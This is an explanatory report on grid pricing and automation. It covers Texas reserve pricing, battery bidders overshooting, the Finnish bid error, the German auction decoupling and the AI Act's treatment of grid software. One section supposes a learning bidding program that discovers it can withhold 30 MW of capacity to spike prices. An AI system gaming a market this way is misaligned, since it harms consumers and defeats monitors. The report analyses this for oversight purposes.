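The two sides disagree less about the cost to consumers than this suggests, since Potomac Economics also says that customers probably bore only a fraction of the $12 billion. That figure measures the effect on the value of energy at real-time prices, much like the $16 billion figure for 2021. Potomac Economics expects customers to pay more over time if the problem continues, because companies that expect high real-time prices will also pay more for power in advance.

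The consultancy Aurora Energy Research, in *ECRS analysis of 2023 ERCOT market price impacts*, disputes the monitor's explanation of the price spikes. It studied ten expensive days in the summer of 2023, when energy costs totaled about $10.6 billion, and concluded that weather and plant failures mattered most. Its simulation suggests that costs would have been $8.3 billion lower if demand had stayed within ERCOT's forecast peak of 82.7 GW.

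Both simulations could be right. When the grid is close to a shortage, any one of several small changes can remove the whole price spike. In the two-plant example with 950 MW of demand and a reserve requirement of 100 MW, the price is $1,050. It falls to $50 if either demand or the requirement is 60 MW lower. An analyst could therefore attribute the full $1,000 increase to either one without ruling out the other. Adding the two estimates would count the same money twice. ERCOT can't control the weather, but it does decide how much reserve to hold and when to release it.

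A more basic disagreement is whether the grid needed so much additional reserve. ERCOT says that it released ECRS 52 times between June 2023 and May 2024:

| Reason for the release | Number of times |
|---|---|
| Expected rapid change in demand, less wind and solar output | 19 |
| Recovering the frequency after losing a large unit | 16 |
| Extra capacity around sunset on days with high demand and little wind | 10 |
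| Transmission overloads in South Texas that could have spread | 7 |

The list shows that operators had a real use for the reserve about once a week on average, but not how much they needed each time or whether another type of reserve could have worked. Potomac Economics estimated that the extra reserve addressed a 0 to 0.2 percent chance of load shedding. It valued this protection at $12 million, while the reserve cost more than $600 million. The valuation depends on a model of rare events, for which such models are hardest to check. Even so, the reserve would have had to be worth 50 times the monitor's estimate to justify its cost.

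The commission viewed ECRS more favourably, saying it had "played a key role" in keeping the grid reliable in the summer and during a cold spell that winter, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas Got Early Warnings About Costly Grid Policy, Records Show* (2024).

### Who could have released the reserve

Concerns arose within days of the launch. Insurance Journal quotes text messages in which an ERCOT employee and a member of the governor's staff discuss complaints about the service. The monitor's director formally raised the issue on 22 September in a presentation to an ERCOT working group. Bivens (2023) linked the shortage prices to the near doubling of reserves in *IMM Concerns with the AS Methodology and Recommended Improvements*. The monitor's estimate for that summer was already $8 billion.

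As in 2021, the monitor could only advise. ERCOT's operators could end a false shortage by releasing the capacity by hand, but Potomac Economics found that they generally did not. An operator on shift has good reasons to hesitate. If a large plant fails just after the release, the operator has less reserve to replace it and will have to explain the decision, whereas the cost of another hour at $5,000 is spread across companies the operator never deals with.

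Bivens left the post in November 2023. HPPR's *Texas power grid watchdog steps down after clash with ERCOT officials* (2023) predicted that her departure would increase speculation that officials wanted to limit the monitor's powers. Whatever her reason for leaving, the monitor needs to be free to criticise the operator, because public criticism is its only tool.

### A trigger without a price floor

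In March 2024, ERCOT's *ECRS Manual Deployment Triggers* proposed a clearer rule, which would have let operators release the reserve once the engine had been at least 40 MW short for ten consecutive minutes. In the example above, the engine is 50 MW short, so operators could act after two dispatch intervals. The rule would still have allowed ten minutes of false scarcity, but it would have given operators a written reason to end it.

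The proposal also required owners to offer this capacity at $750 per MWh or more. With this price floor, releasing the reserve on plant B in the example would lower the price from $5,000 to $750 instead of $50. ERCOT described $750 as a compromise between the $1,000 that generators wanted and the $100 that consumer groups wanted, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT responds to IMM criticisms of its handling of ancillary services*.

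Some floor may be justified, because using reserve for energy leaves the grid less protected and a price of $50 would not reflect that. But the extra risk depends on how much reserve is left. With 150 MW still idle on a grid that needs 100 MW, the extra risk is close to zero, and $750 would be a smaller version of the same false signal. A fixed floor doesn't change with the amount of reserve left, and a figure negotiated between buyers and sellers is a poor measure of the risk of an outage.

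ERCOT's board recommended the change in June 2024, but the commission rejected it on 25 July. The commission dropped the floor and kept the trigger (RTO Insider, *Texas Commission Rejects ECRS Rule Change*, 2024). ERCOT staff then withdrew the proposal and updated the control room procedures instead (RTO Insider, *ERCOT Technical Advisory Committee Briefs*, 2024).

The trigger mattered most while the engine could not use reserve for energy. Bivens noted in 2023 that this restriction would end once ERCOT optimised energy and reserve together in real time, which it has done since December 2025. But people still decide how much reserve to buy and how much each megawatt of it is worth. If they set either figure too high, the engine will again hold back useful capacity, and the resulting price will look like the correct result of an ordinary optimisation.

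## Batteries, generators and consumers that react automatically to prices

Programs can control batteries, power stations, factories and car chargers by reading a price and acting on it without human approval. This makes the price part of the control system. When a grid operator or power exchange publishes a price, many programs read it at about the same time, and their reactions change the balance of supply and demand on which the price was based.

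Automatic reactions to prices help the grid when they are modest and the price is correct. If the price is wrong, they change supply or demand unnecessarily, as when Australian owners withdrew wind and solar output on 10 August 2022. Even if the price is correct, too many programs reacting to it can turn a shortage into a surplus.

### How an automated battery bidder works

Take a battery that can charge or discharge at 10 MW and can take in 20 MWh, of which it gives back 18. A program that trades for it might work like this:

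1. It forecasts the next day's prices, for example €30 per MWh at night and €100 in the evening.
2. It schedules the battery to charge at night for €600 and discharge in the evening for €1,800, which leaves €1,200 before wear.
3. It bids. The stored energy cost about €33 per MWh, but selling it at 17:00 for €50 would use up energy that could earn €100 at 19:00. The program therefore asks for nearly €100 in both hours.
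4. It revises the bid when the forecast changes. If a new weather forecast shows more wind and the expected evening price drops to €60, the program lowers its offers and may sell earlier.

Battery owners who use similar forecasts will tend to revise their bids at the same time and in the same direction. In an auction this does limited harm, because the exchange or dispatch engine adds up the bids and accepts only what it needs. If thirty batteries offer power in an hour that needs 100 MW, the auction takes 100 MW. But when programs react to a published price, nobody adds up the reactions first, so each program responds to the same attractive price without any count of how many others will respond.

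### How a shared reaction overshoots

Suppose a grid is 100 MW short and thirty of these batteries, with a combined output of 300 MW, can react. The operator publishes the balance every minute, but the figures are two minutes old. Each battery discharges at full power when the published figure shows a shortage, stops when it shows a surplus, and otherwise keeps doing what it was doing.

| Minutes | Published balance | Output of the batteries | Actual balance |
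|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 MW | 0 MW | −100 MW |
| 2 to 3 | −100 MW | 300 MW | +200 MW |
| 4 to 5 | +200 MW | 0 MW | −100 MW |
| 6 to 7 | −100 MW | 300 MW | +200 MW |

Each program worked as its owner intended, but the grid now swings by 300 MW every two minutes, and its average imbalance is 150 MW instead of 100 MW.

With only ten batteries, the same program would have ended the shortage in minute 2 and kept the grid in balance. With five, it would have halved the shortage. Once more than 200 MW reacts, the surplus exceeds the original shortage. A program that helps the grid for years can therefore start to harm it just because other people have bought batteries.

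The example leaves out AGC, which would also be correcting the shortage. Its correction would add to the surplus, and the operator would then have to pay other plants to reduce their output.

### The Dutch imbalance signal

The Netherlands encourages this kind of reaction. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, holds certain companies financially responsible for any difference between what their plants and customers were scheduled to do and what they did. It settles these differences every 15 minutes at an imbalance price. TenneT's *Balancing markets* explains that companies may deliberately depart from their schedules when this helps the grid and earns them money, which is called passive balancing. Companies whose deviations worsen the imbalance have to pay.

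To make this possible, TenneT publishes balancing data before the 15 minutes are over. According to TenneT's *Balance delta*, the data include the volumes of balancing energy it has activated and indicative prices for them. They can't include how other companies are about to respond.

The pricing rules give companies a reason to avoid overshoot. TenneT assigns each 15-minute period a "regulation state". State 2 applies to certain periods in which TenneT had to activate energy in both directions, as it would during the swings in the example. Such a period has two prices, an arrangement that TenneT (2021) dates back to 2001. Suppose the price is €400 per MWh for upward energy and −€50 per MWh for downward energy. A company that is short pays €400 per MWh, and one with a surplus also pays, at €50 per MWh, because its price is negative. A company that discharged 2.5 MWh from a battery in the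 hope of earning €1,000 would lose €125 instead. The penalty comes only afterwards, and a program has to predict during the period whether state 2 will apply.

TenneT also began publishing its balance figures faster in March 2022, according to the version history of its *Imbalance Pricing System* (2022). In the battery example, cutting the delay from two minutes to one would halve the length of each swing without reducing its size, because the same 300 MW would still react together. Fresher data may also attract more programs.

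Belgium encourages passive balancing as well. Decuyper, Develder and Helsen (2026) built a simulator of the Belgian market that produces minute-by-minute price signals, and used it to study how batteries react. They say passive balancing can lower the operator's balancing costs and make it easier for owners of flexible equipment to take part. They also warn that the reactions may overshoot when enough capacity takes part, and that the operator could then need to activate more reserve. The simulation shows how this problem can arise, but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice.

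Even when batteries' total response to a price is the right size, they may overload the transformer that connects a district's local network to the transmission grid if most of them are in that district. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) models how profit-maximising companies cause such problems by responding at the same moment, and proposes an imbalance price that takes local congestion into account.

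The practice seems to have helped so far. Doucet (2023) finds that the Netherlands and Belgium need to activate less reserve because of passive balancing. Germany had no official real-time signal, but companies there could use the reserve that operators were activating to estimate when a deviation would be profitable. Companies can therefore still react when the figures are kept private, but they have to rely on guesses, which may be worse than the real figures.

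### Finland, 24 November 2023

A shared reaction to prices is most dangerous when the price is wrong. On 23 November 2023, the trading company Kinect Energy offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW in Finland across all hours of the next day, according to *Regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023), a notice from Nord Pool, the exchange that accepted the bid. Kinect did not have this power to sell. The offer equalled about half of the generation Finland expected for the day, and because it was priced at −€500 per MWh, the auction accepted it ahead of nearly all other offers.

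Finland's power price was −€500 from 14:00 to midnight. It averaged −€203 over the day, compared with about €35 across the Nordic region, according to Bloomberg's *Trader error causes huge plunge in Finnish power prices* (2023).

Kinect told Finland's Energy Authority that an error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by a thousand, according to the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset. The stand-in trading that day didn't know about the error, and Kinect had meant to buy electricity. The size of the bid implies a true wind forecast of about 6 MW, and an industry representative wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts. Kinect had the details of how the error arose removed as trade secrets.

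A person therefore submitted the bid, but that gave little protection because they had no reason to doubt the forecast. All of Finland's wind turbines had produced at most just under 6,000 MW that winter, so comparing the bid with the capacity of Kinect's own wind farm would have immediately shown that it was wrong.

The physical danger came from the plants that the false offer had displaced. Their owners had sold nothing for Friday afternoon and risked having to pay to deliver any power they generated without a buyer. If they had followed the price and shut down, Finland would have had a severe shortage in freezing weather, even though the price indicated a huge surplus. Finland gives this account in the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), and adds that officials also feared Kinect, a small company, would walk away from its commitments.

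The exchanges refused to correct the result, so the Finnish grid operator Fingrid had to persuade people to ignore it. In *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer* (2023), published on Thursday evening, Fingrid asked producers to offer their plants again in the intraday market, where companies trade until shortly before delivery, and asked consumers to use no more electricity than on a normal Friday. It also stopped intraday sales from Finland to Sweden for the day.

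This worked. Producers stayed available and offered power at about €70 to €80 per MWh, although they could have asked for nearly €10,000. Kinect bought back almost everything it had wrongly sold. Selling 5,787 MW for 24 hours at −€203 per MWh and buying it back at €75 would cost about €39 million. Press reports put Kinect's loss at around €50 million, so it probably paid more than €75 for some of the power.

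It is less clear how much consumers reacted. MTV Uutiset says the negative prices pushed demand to a record for the year, while Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) describes demand as slightly above normal. Fingrid's *Siirtojen hallinta 2023* (2024) puts the year's peak three days later, so any record was brief.

Fingrid's appeal reached people, but it would not have stopped a water heater or car charger that switches on automatically when the price is low. Finland was fortunate to have too few of these devices to matter much. An operator that relies on public appeals also needs a way to mark a price as wrong in the data feed, so that programs can ignore it too.

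It is also unclear whether the exchange missed the bid or saw it and let it through. An editor on Montel's energy news podcast *Plugged In* thought Nord Pool's system had flagged the bid and nobody had followed it up, but he wasn't certain. Norway's energy regulator, NVE-RME, found in *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) that Nord Pool had not broken its obligations under the European market rules. A separate Finnish investigation was still open at the time.

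Finland asked the European Commission to require exchanges to correct obvious errors. Nord Pool's *Day-ahead Market Regulations* (2025) allow the exchange to contact a company about a bid that looks wrong, but say it "shall have no obligation to". One argument for leaving the exchange some discretion is that a company could otherwise call any losing bid a mistake, but that is a poor reason not to phone the company before the auction, when no one has relied on the price yet.

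### Germany, 26 June 2024

Seven months after a wrong bid was submitted in Finland, an auction in Germany received genuine bids but had lost its connection to the rest of Europe.

European exchanges normally send their bids to one joint calculation, which also sets how much power flows between countries. On 25 June 2024, the exchange EPEX SPOT installed an upgrade at 10:08, less than two hours before bidding for the next day was due to close, and its trading system became unavailable. EPEX SPOT withdrew the upgrade, but customers still had trouble connecting. According to SDAC (2024), the report of the joint auction's operators, time ran out at 13:05 and the other exchanges went ahead without EPEX SPOT. EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024) reports that the system was working properly again at 13:38.

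EPEX SPOT then held separate auctions for Germany and several other countries, with no power flowing between them. Germany's price reached €2,325.83 per MWh, according to SMARD, the German regulator's data site. Austria's reached about €2,000, while prices from the joint auction were not unusual, according to Jachmann (2024), writing for the Austrian grid operator in *Aktuelle Entwicklungen auf den Strommärkten*. Electricity for the same hour in the same country therefore had two very different prices, depending on which exchange a company used.

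EPEX SPOT is right to say that its prices accurately reflected the orders it received, but that doesn't make them a good guide to whether Germany was short of power. The exchange matched those orders in an auction without imports, while the joint auction had all the cross-border capacity within the region. SDAC reports no threat to grid security anywhere in Europe.

The fallback arrangements for links to the Nordic countries moved little power either. Operators auctioned the capacity of each link separately. Between 19:00 and 20:00 on 26 June, they offered 2,260 MW from western Denmark to Germany. Traders obtained 525 MW but scheduled no deliveries on it. They didn't schedule more than 150 MW on that link in any hour of the day. One likely reason is that Nordic prices didn't come out until 17:40, so traders had to decide without knowing the Danish price.

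The high price still led the German steelmaker Feralpi Stahl to stop its plant for 24 hours, apparently on 26 June. GMK Center's *Sharp fluctuations in electricity prices in Germany threaten the stable operation* reports its chief executive as saying that the stoppage caused a six-figure loss but that running would have caused a seven-figure one. Stopping was the right decision for the company, but Germany lost a day of steel production from that plant without an electricity shortage to justify it.

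Some households also pay the exchange price. heise online's *Technical error on the electricity exchange* reports that the supplier Awattar warned its customers by e-mail, and that anyone charging an electric car without checking the price would pay far more than expected. But SMARD displayed the normal prices from the other exchanges, so a charger programmed to read that site would have charged the car through the most expensive hours.

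This was only the sixth such failure in more than 3,700 sessions of the joint auction, and a seventh followed in July, when the Czech exchange had trouble with its own system. As in Australia in 2022, the trigger was an update that went live on a trading day. EPEX SPOT could have installed its upgrade in the afternoon, leaving most of a day to reverse it before the next auction.

### What price response did in a cold week

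Six weeks after the false price, Finland had a real shortage, and the same habit of watching prices helped. The first week of January 2024 was exceptionally cold. Demand peaked at 14,993 MW on Wednesday, well above the 14,300 MW Fingrid had expected as the winter's maximum. By Thursday, faults and maintenance had taken nearly 1,500 MW of generation out of service. On Friday the price rose to a record €1,896 per MWh for one hour and averaged €891 over the day.

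Demand fell even though the cold continued. Fingrid's *Sähköjärjestelmän toiminta talvella 2023–2024* (2024) attributes the fall to customers' response to prices and to public communication. Customers also moved consumption from day to night. Finland usually uses about 2,000 MW less at night than by day, but on some days that week the difference was only a few hundred megawatts. The country had bought no emergency generating reserve for that winter, so this response partly took the place of one.

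Fingrid doesn't separate the effect of prices from the effect of its appeals, or automatic responses from people turning down the heating themselves. The week still shows why regulators would be unwise to suppress price response, even though it can do harm. If customers had ignored the price in January, load shedding would have been more likely.

### Could a bidding program learn to withhold capacity?

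A program that learns from its profits could find a way to cause a shortage without anyone telling it to. In the two-plant example with 880 MW of demand, plant B makes no profit as long as it offers all of its 400 MW at its cost of $50, because the price is then also $50.

Now suppose that a learning program runs plant B and sometimes tries out a different offer. One day it offers only 370 MW. Reserve falls to 90 MW, 10 MW below the requirement, so the energy price jumps to $1,050 and the reserve price to $1,000:

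| Plant B's offer | Energy price | Profit on 280 MW of energy | Profit on reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| 370 MW | $1,050 | $280,000 an hour | $90,000 an hour |

If the program repeats whatever earned the most, it will offer 370 MW from then on. Plant A's profit also rises, from $30 to $1,030 per megawatt-hour, so seeking profit would not lead a similar program there to counteract the 370 MW offer.

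This simulation on paper makes learning far too easy. The same hour repeats as often as the program needs, no other plant can fill the gap, and no monitor questions the missing 30 MW. On a real grid, the weather, demand and competing offers change every day, so it would be much harder for a program to link a smaller offer to a higher price.

After prices peaked on dark, windless days in late 2024, German authorities investigated whether producers had withheld capacity. The competition authority found no abusive withholding, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2025). The five largest producers had an average of about 170 MW available but unused in the early evening of 6 November, and about 410 MW in the late afternoon of 12 December. Most of this was storage or expensive plants that owners tend to sell in the intraday market. The authority examined the large producers as companies, so its inquiry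 doesn't rule out that a learning program could withhold capacity elsewhere.

Meter readings alone don't show whether a battery is holding back power to raise the price. A battery might sell nothing at 17:00 because its owner expects a better price at 19:00, which helps the grid, since power is probably scarcer then. To tell whether this was the reason, a monitor needs the forecast the program was using at the time, so the owner has to have saved it.

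### What the grid operator can see and limit

A grid operator can see and command the capacity that owners offer it. In Texas and Australia, large batteries bid into the dispatch engine and receive orders from it. In Europe, an operator can activate the reserve that companies have offered. But when a company reacts passively to a published price, the operator has no bid to accept or order to withdraw. It sees only the effect on the area's balance, mixed with every other change in supply and demand.

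Limits on bids are the simplest protection. In one of Finland's balancing markets, software rejects any bid above 999 MW or priced above €15,000 or below -€15,000, and checks a company's bids against a limit for its whole portfolio, according to Fingrid's *Validation rules*. A single bid of 5,787 MW would fail, but someone could split it into six bids that each pass, so the portfolio limit is the more important check. Bidding closes 25 minutes before each quarter-hour, after which no program can revise its offer.

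Bid limits don't help when programs react without bidding. Here is what some other remedies would do to the thirty batteries in the earlier example:

| Remedy | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Let the batteries change by at most 50 MW a minute in total | The imbalance stays within 50 MW after minute 2 | Help arrives more slowly after a large loss |
| Publish the balance five minutes late instead of two | The swings are just as large and last longer | Makes the problem worse |
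| Publish it only after the quarter-hour has ended | No reaction to the signal, so the operator has to cover the 100 MW | Companies may guess the balance from other data |
| Have owners report what they are about to do | Each battery could supply a third of its power, 100 MW in total | Needs prompt data from every owner |

Ramp limits look like the best compromise in this example because they keep most of the benefit. They would need to become stricter as more batteries connect, since a limit on each battery does not limit their combined response. Delay is the riskiest choice because it works only if it is long enough to stop companies from reacting to the signal at all. With a moderate delay, companies still react, but to outdated information. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) considers the question for Sweden, where recent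 changes have made prices more volatile, and stresses the value of price signals that companies can predict and interpret.

European law also puts duties on the owners of the software. A Fingrid webinar (2025) explains the rules on algorithmic trading in REMIT, the EU regulation on wholesale energy markets. The rules cover programs that decide on orders with little or no human intervention, including in balancing markets, whether or not they count as AI. Companies that use such programs must notify the authorities, test and monitor the programs, and set limits that prevent erroneous orders.

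These duties suit a case like Finland's, where a limit at the company would have stopped the bid, but they suit overshoot less well. Each of the thirty batteries would pass a test on its own, because one battery reacting to a shortage of 100 MW only helps. The problem would show up only in a test of all thirty together, and no single owner has the data for that. The grid operator is best placed to run the test, but it would need to know how many batteries react to its signal and what rule they follow.

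## Which grid software is AI and which follows fixed rules

Of the thirty batteries in the overshoot example, one might follow a one-sentence rule, while another relies on a price forecast with thousands of fitted parameters. They look the same from outside, and a seller could call either of them AI. Whoever checks them needs to know the difference, because an engineer can find a mistake in a written rule by reading it, but has to look for mistakes in a program that learned from data by testing it on cases it might get wrong. Whether software counts as AI also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI.

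### Five kinds of software

| Kind | How it produces an output | Grid example | What sets its numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Checks written conditions and takes the matching action | Automatic load shedding | Engineers |
| Feedback control | Measures an error, acts to reduce it and measures again | Automatic generation control (AGC) | Engineers |
| Optimisation | Searches for the cheapest solution within the constraints | Dispatch engine | People choose the penalties, while offers and meters supply the rest |
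| Learned model | Applies parameters fitted to past data | Demand forecasting | Past data |
| Language model | Generates text using parameters fitted to a very large body of text | Control-room assistant | Mostly past text |

One rule could fully describe a load-shedding relay: "If the frequency falls below 49 Hz, disconnect these customers." Anyone can work out without a computer what the relay will do at 48.9 Hz.

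AGC is harder to predict, even though its formula is short, because each action changes the next measurement. Suppose the area control error is −600 MW and the controller corrects a tenth of the error in each cycle. The error shrinks to −540 MW, then to −486 MW, and after ten cycles about −209 MW is left. If an engineer mistakenly set the fraction to 2.5 and the plants could follow, the error would go from −600 MW to +900 MW and then to −1,350 MW. These growing swings would come from applying a fixed formula repeatedly, without any learning, even though nobody explicitly programmed them.

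The dispatch engine also calculates an answer that nobody wrote in advance. People specify the costs and limits, and the program finds that plant A should produce 600 MW and plant B 280 MW. The state estimator is in the same group because it searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the meter readings consistent.

A learned model can be tiny. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to two winters of data and gets this forecast:

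demand in MW = 800 − 8 × temperature in °C

At −10 °C it predicts 880 MW. Both numbers come from data, so this is a learned model, although anyone can read it. A neural network for the same job might have thousands of parameters and also use cloud cover, the day of the week and recent demand. Nobody could point to a single parameter that makes its forecast for a cold Monday differ from its forecast for a cold Sunday.

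Language models are also learned models, but they take and return free text, so engineers can't list the possible outputs in advance. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) describe them as producing the most plausible continuation of a prompt. That works well for a summary, but a production order has to respect every limit on the network, and Dai and colleagues argue that an instruction in a prompt can't enforce such a limit. They also distrust soft penalties. Dispatch engines use penalties for many of their limits, but they show each violation in megawatts and charge a price for it that somebody chose. Dai and colleagues make a conceptual argument for keeping the optimiser in charge; they don't test any grid software or measure how much worse the alternative would be.

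### Four questions that sort a system

A system's brochure is a poor guide to its kind. These questions work better:

1. Where do its parameters come from?
2. Can someone read the rule behind a particular output?
3. Does its behaviour change with new data?
4. If part of it is learned, does that part decide or only supply an input?

Grid software can follow fixed rules and still use numbers fitted to data. In Texas, ERCOT fitted the reserve demand curves in its dispatch engine to eleven years of reserve levels, and those curves affect today's prices. But anyone can look up the curves, and they stay the same until ERCOT replaces them. Calling the engine a learned model because its curves were fitted to data would stretch the term to cover most engineering.

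The third question is whether the software's response to the same input changes over time. AGC gives a new output every few seconds because the measurements change, but its response to a given measurement stays the same. A forecasting model that retrains every night can predict 880 MW for a cold evening on Monday and 900 MW for an identical evening on Tuesday. Retraining changes the program, so a test done on Monday covers a slightly different version from the one running on Tuesday.

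### Hard cases

A dispatch engine that gets its demand figure from a learned forecast is still an optimiser. The forecast supplies an input, and the engine decides the orders. But the forecast can determine the price. In the two-plant example, a forecast of 880 MW gives a price of $50 and one of 950 MW gives $1,050, with the same plants, offers and penalties. An engineer can find out which program caused a strange price by rerunning the engine with a corrected forecast. If the price returns to normal, the forecast was the cause. It makes sense to treat the two as separate programs, with separate tests and separate on-call staff.

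A battery bidder advertised as AI can be built in different ways. The program described earlier could combine a learned forecast, an optimiser for the schedule and a written rule for the offers. The owner can then see that it offered power at nearly €100 at 17:00 because the forecast for 19:00 was €100. The bidder could instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and favours those that earn more money. If such a program chooses the offers directly, there may be no separate forecast to inspect, and it could find the trick of withholding 30 MW without anyone having written it. Because both products can be called AI, a buyer or regulator learns much more by asking which part sets the offer.

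Suppose an electricity supplier remotely raises the thermostat setting in 10,000 air-conditioned homes by 2 °C whenever the price passes $1,000. This is a fixed rule, though a learned model may also be involved, for example to forecast which afternoons will be expensive or to guess when residents will come home. Either way, residents would have the same complaint, that another party changed the setting. Clear consent and an override button would address it.

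The expert systems of the 1980s were called AI although they learned nothing from data. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as rules. A control-room program might contain the rule "if both breakers on a line have opened and its voltage reads zero, suspect a fault on that line", and chain it with several hundred others to diagnose a disturbance. By the four questions, this is a rule-based system, because people wrote every rule, an engineer can trace each conclusion, and new data doesn't change the rules. Its makers called it AI because they were trying to reproduce an expert's reasoning, which was a reasonable use of the term then. It is harder to check than a relay, since one new rule can change conclusions that depend on many others.

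### Why the definitions disagree

Article 3(1) of the AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Whether software counts as AI depends almost entirely on whether it infers in this way. A system may adapt after it goes into use but doesn't have to, so a forecasting model that nobody ever retrains can still be AI in law.

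The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it includes approaches that infer from "encoded knowledge", as an expert system does with rules that people wrote. A program with several hundred handwritten rules fits both descriptions.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) were meant to settle such cases. The European Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, and the final text is dated 29 July. Applied to grid software, its examples point in these directions:

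| Software | Reason to count it as AI | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding | None | It follows fixed rules that people wrote |
| Dispatch engine | "Search and optimisation methods" are on the list of AI techniques | Long-established use can indicate basic data processing |
| Learned shortcut that helps the engine solve faster | It learned from data | Learned aids to optimisation are outside the definition |
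| Forecast that repeats last week's average | None | It is a simple prediction |
| Forecast from smart meters, weather and customers' habits | Energy forecasts of this kind are a named example of AI | None |
| Expert system | Expert systems are on the list of AI techniques | Another passage mentions "non-AI" expert systems in medical devices |
| Language model | Text generators are a named example of AI | None |

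The dispatch engine is the hardest to classify. Read literally, the definition of AI covers its optimisation method but not a learned program that makes it run faster. Even so, dispatch engines probably fall outside the definition, because they solve a well-established kind of problem and operators have used them for many years. But age is an odd test, since it makes no difference to an engineer checking a faulty constraint.

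The guidelines also give an example close to grid dispatch, in which a satellite operator uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. The European Commission leaves this outside the definition of AI. A grid operator that predicts demand with machine learning and allocates production looks similar, but machine-learned forecasts of energy consumption count as AI. The straight-line forecast above might also fall outside the definition, because the guidelines list linear regression among the established methods.

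Lawyers noticed the problem as soon as the draft appeared. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic behind the examples and argues that they magnify the contradiction in the recital. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) makes a similar complaint. The final text still contains both the list that includes optimisation methods and the exclusions, so the criticism still applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means.

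International standards don't resolve this. ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology that the Commission quotes, defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". A note adds that in AI a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. Read on its own, this would cover the load-shedding relay, which derives a conclusion from a fact (48.9 Hz) and a rule (disconnect below 49 Hz). That doesn't make the relay AI, because the passage defines only inference, but it does mean that quoting the standard can't distinguish the relay from the expert system.

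The definitions serve different purposes. A definition in a terminology standard has to cover every technique in the field, including those from the 1980s. A legal definition has to be broad enough that companies can't avoid the law by choosing another technique, but not so broad that it covers every spreadsheet. Neither definition is much use to an engineer who wants to know how a program is likely to fail.

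### What the AI Act requires for electricity

Meeting the definition has few consequences by itself, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists three conditions for infrastructure, all of which have to be met:

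- The supplier intends the AI system to be a safety component.
- The system helps to manage or operate critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.
- The company using it is one that a member state has designated as a critical entity.

The first condition excludes the most. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting dangerous behaviour, preventing harm or limiting its consequences. Software that optimises cost or efficiency doesn't count. A backup system that could prevent the harm also weighs against the high-risk label. The draft is open to change, but its examples for electricity, which the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats, show how narrow the category is:

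| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control that protect a site's perimeter | Demand forecasts |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Forecasts of the grid's imbalance over 15 minutes |
| | Warnings of likely outages, which operators can act on |
| | Detection of anomalies that a human operator checks |
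| | Monitoring for cyberattacks |

Little of the grid's core software meets both tests for the high-risk class. Load-shedding relays protect the grid directly, but they follow fixed rules and so aren't AI. Demand forecasting software is often AI but doesn't protect the grid directly, and the dispatch engine would probably fail both tests. Software that meets both includes learned programs that spot instability or choose which customers to disconnect.

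Anomaly detection appears in both columns, and it is hard to see what separates the two entries. In one example, the program is high-risk because it supports an operator's decision, while in the other, it isn't high-risk, partly because of the operator's check. Yet the European Commission also states in the draft that human involvement doesn't affect the class, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A company can cite a person's role only to show that the software does a narrow task, such as preparatory work. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, since directly protecting a grid is hardly preparatory.

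The imbalance forecast is the most questionable exclusion. The European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead companies in the market and affect the stability of the grid, but considers the link to physical harm too indirect. In the battery example, one outdated figure was enough to switch 300 MW on or off. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* describes a broader test for AI in regulated products such as lifts, under which a part also counts as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. The exclusion would be much harder to defend if that test applied to electricity.

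Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding oversight doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class. If a company bought a learned program that orders load shedding and added a dispatcher to approve each order, the program would still be high-risk, and the company would still have to show that the oversight met the Act's requirements. The other duties for high-risk systems include risk management, control of the data and transparency. Systems that work together count as one. If a learned forecast feeds a learned program that chooses customers to disconnect, the supplier can't exempt the forecast just because it only supplies an input.

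None of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were lacking. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The new date doesn't depend on the other standards being ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

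High-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the Act's duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives other grid companies a reason to install learned safety software early. It also raises the legal question of whether retraining counts as a design change, since new parameters can change how a model behaves even when its design stays the same. If retraining doesn't count, a program could come to behave very differently from the one its owner first installed without ever coming under the Act.

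### The failures by type of software

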